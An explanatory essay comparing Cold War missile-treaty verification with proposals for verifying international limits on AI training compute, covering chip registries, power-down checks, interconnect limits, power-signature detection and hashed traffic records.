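Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, which is the best answer to the worry that the chips are small and easy to move. Scher and colleagues report that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, that two or three companies dominate the special memory AI chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Belfield compares this with nuclear technology, where each item under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Only about one in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip, so a registry could also leave out nearly all chips.

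Monitoring at TSMC would need an unusual legal arrangement, because Taiwan could not simply join a treaty that China leads. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Concentration in the chip industry helps least with chips that a country makes for itself. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia, but the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026 were equivalent to about 690,000 H100s. The American government could not find these chips from Nvidia's or TSMC's sales records alone. It would need access to Chinese records and factories, much as it once needed monitors at Votkinsk.

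AI chips and data centres also differ from the weapons declared under START because private companies own them, whereas START's parties owned their weapons. Governments would have to compel companies to report, as the United States did by law in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Companies would worry about revealing their plans to competitors, but they already keep invoices and delivery records for equipment this expensive, which an auditor could use.

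### What governments already require

No treaty obliges governments to exchange lists of AI chips. Existing disclosures come from domestic rules written for other purposes, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that there is no comprehensive public database of data centre locations.

In the United States, data centres normally need air quality permits for their generators, and many local governments publish the applications, which can show the number and capacity of the generators and sometimes the site's layout. These have already worked as a small declaration that others could check. In 2024, xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis. Aerial photographs showed 35 there by April 2025, and the company began dismantling the extra ones after public complaints. In October a satellite image showed 12. But permit rules and publication practices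 vary by place, and a turbine permit does not show how many chips the turbines power.

European energy rules come closer to a regular inventory. Under a 2024 European Commission regulation, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power report their energy use, floor area and other details each year. On paper, the threshold is low enough to include the six-rack cluster described above. The reports would help with a power check, but they are not a register of AI chips.

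American export controls govern who may buy AI chips and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues describe restrictions that covered dozens of countries by late 2025. That November, the Commerce Department decided to allow sales of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates. Controlling who buys a chip is different from tracking it after the sale. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like the "know your customer" rules that banks follow.

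The United States went further for a time. Belfield describes a requirement that American companies notify the government of large data centres, the largest training runs and big computing jobs for foreign customers. The requirement was based on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The chip registry, mandatory serial number reports and the 90-day international register are all still proposals. US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, which would require remote location checks for exported chips. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Belfield proposes an even smaller first step, in which officials and companies would meet in technical working groups to discuss what data centres should report and how governments could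 share that information.

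## Do open displays, visible differences and telemetry have counterparts for AI?

A register could show governments where AI chips are, but the same chips can be used both to train AI models and to run them. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and then run the finished model to answer users' questions. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban large training runs but let existing models keep running, so governments would need to know what the chips in a declared building are doing.

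### Switching off on request

An open display brought missile launchers out of their garages so that satellites could count them. Opening the roof of a data centre would reveal much less. Satellite images might show rows of cabinets and perhaps how many were full, which would help check a declared count. But the cabinets would look the same whether the chips were training a new model, running an old one or forecasting the weather, because the chips' use depends on software, which the owner can change in minutes.

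Outsiders can tell from the heat the chips give off whether they are working at all, so the nearest counterpart to a display is an agreed power-down. Scher and colleagues propose a lasting version, in which the owner must switch off a site's chips if the proposed technical body cannot establish that they are doing only permitted work. Inspectors or approved devices must then keep confirming that the chips stay off. A lasting shutdown resembles START's demolished silos more than its six-hour displays. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider complete shutdown a reliable last resort, because cutting the power at one point can shut down a whole building.

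Neither proposal includes a short display, but one is easy to imagine. Suppose a site's owner declares that each of its four halls draws 42 megawatts, and another government asks for one hall to be switched off from 08:00 to 14:00. The site's electricity use should fall by 42 megawatts, the fans above that hall should stop, and infrared images should show it cooling. A fall of 60 megawatts would mean that the hall had been using more power than declared. A fall of 30 megawatts would be ambiguous, since the hall might have been partly idle beforehand or might still be partly on.

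*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposed infrared imaging and energy monitoring to find undeclared data centres, and the same sensors could be used to observe a power-down. Small sites would probably be hard to monitor by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and none of the four below. A one-megawatt site typically uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. Analysts would not have to recognise a site that had been declared, but a small one would give off less heat for them to measure.

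Even a perfect power-down would show only that the chips did no work for six hours. Developers routinely save the state of a training run, so they could resume the run soon afterwards. The test would be most useful for checking a claim that a hall is permanently off, because any sustained load would contradict that claim.

Such a display would also be more disruptive than parking launchers outside for a morning. Seven six-hour displays a year, the quota under START, would take up 42 hours, or about half of one percent of a hall's annual computing time, though customers might mind the interruptions more than the lost hours.

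### Can a site be built to run models but not train them?

SALT II's functionally related observable differences linked an aircraft's appearance to what it could do. An AI treaty would need a similar visible difference to distinguish sites that can train large models from sites that can only run them. Cooling equipment and substations would not help much, because both kinds of site can use the same chips and the same amount of power.

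The links between chips are more promising. In a large training run, thousands of chips each process part of the data, then combine their corrections to the weights before the next step. Once a model is trained, separate groups of chips can run it for different users and send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest limiting the connections between groups. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a slow link to everything else.

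An illustrative calculation shows why this could work. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and each correction takes two bytes, so a group has to send 200 gigabytes at every training step. Suppose the same group normally produces 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second for its users. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), the common streaming format wraps each token in about 200 bytes of packaging. Sending the text would then require a link of about 20 megabytes a second. One set of corrections would take 10,000 seconds, or almost three hours, to send over that link, while a normal training run completes a step about once a second.

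This difference is tied to function, but satellites cannot see it. It resembles the covers on the B-1 bomber's pylon joints, which inspectors had to check up close. Technicians could also reverse it by replacing cables and switches, so Scher and Thiergart would combine the limit with physical access and monitoring, which would not require access to the owner's code.

| Difference | Tied to function? | How an owner could reverse it | Who could check it |
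|---|---|---|---|
| Slow links between groups of chips | Yes, with current training methods | Replace cables and switches | Inspectors or cameras |
| Chips designed only to run models | Yes | Replace the chips | Inspectors |
| Software limits on a chip's speed or numerical precision | Partly | Change the software | Inspectors with access to the settings |
| Separate buildings for AI and other computing | No | Move equipment | Inspectors |
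| A mark on the roof | No | Repaint it | Satellites |

Chips designed only to run models would be the hardest difference to reverse, and Scher and Thiergart list them among the technologies whose development would have to start early. The idea of separate buildings comes from the draft by Scher and colleagues, who cite START's rule against basing ICBMs at space launch sites. The mark on the roof is the AI equivalent of a painted stripe on a bomber, and it is the only feature in the table that a satellite could easily check.

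The link limit has another weakness, because each group can still train a model by itself. A closed group of 128 H100 chips could perform 10^24 operations, the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, in about three months. Slow links would therefore suit a treaty with a much higher ceiling, unless the groups were smaller. Smaller groups, however, may have too few closely connected chips to run the largest models.

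Negotiators could treat sites whose use is unclear as SALT II treated missile launchers. Any site without the agreed limits would count as a training site, whatever its owner used it for. Owners who only run models would then have a reason to accept the limits.

### What a record of computation could show

START's telemetry tapes showed what a missile had done in flight. Scher and colleagues cite them as a precedent for sharing records of how chips are used. Cloud companies already keep some of these records for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists chip type, hours used, network layout, power drawn and traffic. It also warns that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

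Large training runs make a site's power use rise and fall in a rhythm. The chips compute together, draw less power while they exchange corrections, and start again. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this pattern and wrote a program that follows the rhythm even as it speeds up and slows down. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the program detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data. It also raised a false alarm in 1 percent of five-minute periods without a large training run, which would mean about three a day at every site.

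They therefore tested a method that combines a whole day's evidence and has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. They also tried eight general ways of disguising the rhythm. The most effective hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the day-long test still detected 87 percent of those runs. In small-scale trials, an operator using this disguise needed 93 percent more computing to train an equally good model.

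These results come from simulated data centres, partly because companies keep measurements from real ones private. Some legitimate workloads draw power in a similar pattern and would trigger false alarms. Energy storage between the chips and the meter could also flatten the pattern. Operators already treat the power swings as an engineering problem, so such smoothing might become common for innocent reasons.

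A meter is less useful for measuring how much computing took place. To weigh a missile, analysts could rely on the fixed relation between thrust, mass and acceleration. The corresponding equation for a chip is

energy used = operations × energy per operation + overhead.

The operator can change the energy per operation, for example by storing numbers in a shorter format. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measured values from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation on an Nvidia A100 chip. Even within one common 16-bit format, the values ranged from 1.10 to 2.19.

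Suppose the declared work uses 42 percent of the chip's capacity. A verifier who does not know the energy per operation has to allow for 2.19, but the work may have needed only 1.10. The unused allowance could have powered undeclared operations. In the worst case Kimpson and colleagues calculated, these amount to 116 percent of what the chip could do in its declared format over the whole period. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work might use a faster format.

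That is an upper bound, and it assumes several conditions that might not occur together. One example schedule could hide at least 41 percent. If verifiers could also repeat the declared work under known conditions and impose the strictest of the other restrictions considered, the upper bound would fall to 5.9 percent. Power records therefore look more useful for recognising a large training run than for enforcing a ceiling on operations.

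### Keeping the contents secret

START required open telemetry from missile tests, with exceptions for at most eleven tests a year. Most AI proposals would instead keep information secret by default and disclose only enough to check a particular claim. Disclosure is riskier for AI because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, whereas a rival can't build a missile from its acceleration profile. Records of a model's traffic could also expose customers' questions and a company's training methods.

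Cankaya and colleagues propose a way for an operator to commit to its records without handing them over. Devices on every cable into and out of a data centre would calculate a hash of the traffic, a short code derived from the data. The monitoring government would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Later, the government could pick a hash and require the operator to send the corresponding data to a secure facility for checking. If anyone had altered the data, it would no longer match the hash.

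The government would need to challenge only a random sample of the records. If an operator had falsified one record in a thousand, the government would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record by challenging 3,200 at random. The arithmetic is the same as for missile serial numbers.

The proposal is meant to make it infeasible to send the results of a secret computation out of the building unnoticed over the monitored cables, but it would not stop the computation itself. Inspectors would still have to watch for other cables, radio links and people carrying storage devices out. The operator would have to store all the traffic for as long as the treaty required.

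The people checking the data might steal it. Baker and colleagues suggest checking it on small "trusted clusters" that both sides would guard. The monitoring side would supply and secure the computers, while the monitored side would control what left the room. The computers could repeat randomly chosen parts of a training run and report whether the results matched.

Sensors might also be used to spy. To reduce that risk, Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, published designs, take apart a random sample and restrict what the devices can transmit.

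Encryption would be harder to handle for AI than it was for missile tests, where START could ban it on most flights because the tester lost little by broadcasting openly. Data centres need encryption to protect customers and keep out thieves. But Baker and colleagues point out that devices recording traffic between chips are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the owner shares the key. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the operator would keep old keys and give them to the checking facility after the sessions ended.

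Scher and colleagues expect military and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring at their own data centres. They would allow more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, but they concede that different rules for different sites might seem unfair.

### How could the other side trust the record?

Under START, analysts could compare the other side's telemetry tape with what their own antennas picked up during the flight. A data centre makes no comparable broadcast. Its traffic travels through cables inside a guarded building, and the operator controls the chips that would produce any record. Better security features could help, but Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in such features from Intel and AMD in 2024.

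An independent power meter is the closest substitute for a foreign antenna, because the operator cannot edit its readings. The readings still need a baseline for comparison. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that records the current a chip draws during permitted work, then flags anything that looks different, without needing examples of forbidden work.

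Kimpson recorded a single Nvidia H200 chip for 23.4 hours. The monitor caught all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of only declared work. But its performance depended heavily on the first recordings. When those recordings left out idle periods, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97 percent of the declared idle time. That failure would be obvious, but a more serious one occurred when training had contaminated the recordings, because the monitor could then miss hidden training without raising any false alarms.

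Inspectors could test the monitor by running a known training workload, but Kimpson found that this test does not expose every contaminated recording. Inspectors would therefore need to control what the chip does while they record the reference.

Verifiers can also check declared work by re-running part of it. If the operator claims that certain code and data produced a model, a trusted cluster can repeat a random segment and compare the results. They may not match exactly, because AI calculations can vary between runs. Baker and colleagues add that an operator might fake a result it never computed, so verifiers would need further tests. Re-running also cannot detect undeclared work, so they combine it with sensors that estimate total work.

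### How soon could these methods work?

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most verification methods needed years of research. Inspectors could substitute for some of the missing technology if governments gave them enough access. One design under development would put a secure processor beside each AI chip to check its activity, inside an enclosure that could disable the chip if someone tampered with it.

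| Method | Nearest missile measure | Readiness, according to proponents |
|---|---|---|
| Power-down confirmed by inspectors | Open display or elimination | Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as reliable at known sites |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Distinguishing feature | Scher and Thiergart expect only minor changes to existing technology |
| Secure processor beside each chip | Telemetry | Scher and Thiergart estimate under two years to design and test one version, before fitting it to existing chips |
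| Power meter for a whole site | Telemetry | Kimpson and colleagues have tested it only in simulation and plan a study with real equipment |
| Hashes of traffic entering and leaving a site | Telemetry | Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to take a small team a few months |
| Recorders on all traffic between chips | Telemetry | Baker and colleagues think the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
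| Security features built into chips | Telemetry | Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for ideal versions |

A demonstration device does not show that a system could withstand a hostile government's efforts to defeat it over several years. Monitoring every chip could also require millions of sensors, although Baker and colleagues suggest that one per rack might be enough if governments accepted larger errors. They consider interviews and protection for whistleblowers the quickest methods to introduce, but nobody knows how well these would work against a state that chose its staff carefully.

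### Where the comparison with missiles breaks down

The United States could photograph Soviet launchers and record Soviet telemetry before there was any agreement, and cooperation made its sensors more useful. But most of the sensors proposed for monitoring AI computation would have to be attached to the owner's cables. If a government stopped cooperating, as Russia did under New START in 2023, the other side would lose those measurements. It could still watch cooling fans and new construction, but these would not show whether a known site had started a forbidden training run.

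Fujimoto and Benz (2026) raise a related objection in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Arms control has depended on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors used neutron readings to tell SS-20 missiles from SS-25s. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable test can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm.

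The monitoring proposals avoid that question by measuring electricity, traffic and operations. This makes verification easier, but the treaty then works only if large amounts of computing are a good guide to danger. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that choosing technical rules that reduce the risk is a separate problem.

Fujimoto and Benz also see the leading role of private companies as an obstacle. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already monitor private businesses closely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without government inspectors present. These examples show that a government can supervise its own companies, but they are less useful for judging whether it would let a rival's inspectors in.

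An agreement would also have to satisfy more than two governments. Smaller states might not have the intelligence services to check the largest powers themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest that they could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would have a strong interest in exposing the other's violations. Smaller states would have less reason for reassurance if the two had agreed to overlook some violations.

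Technical change may be the hardest problem for any fixed rule. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, four set a ceiling for training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If better methods keep cutting the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that needs 10^27 operations today will need only 10^24 in a little over six years. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to weaken the search for hidden sites first, because smaller sites are harder to find. They think monitoring at declared sites will hold up better, since it covers each chip however low the ceiling falls.

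That reply does not fully protect the limit on links between chips. Scher and colleagues base their case for the limit on 2025 training methods, and newer methods may need less communication between chips. Their treaty would restrict research into such methods and let its technical body revise the thresholds. Without those restrictions, the same annual improvement would let a closed group of 128 chips do the work of 384 after one year. To keep each group's training ability constant, inspectors would have to cut the group to about 43 chips, even if the owner needed all 128 to run its model.
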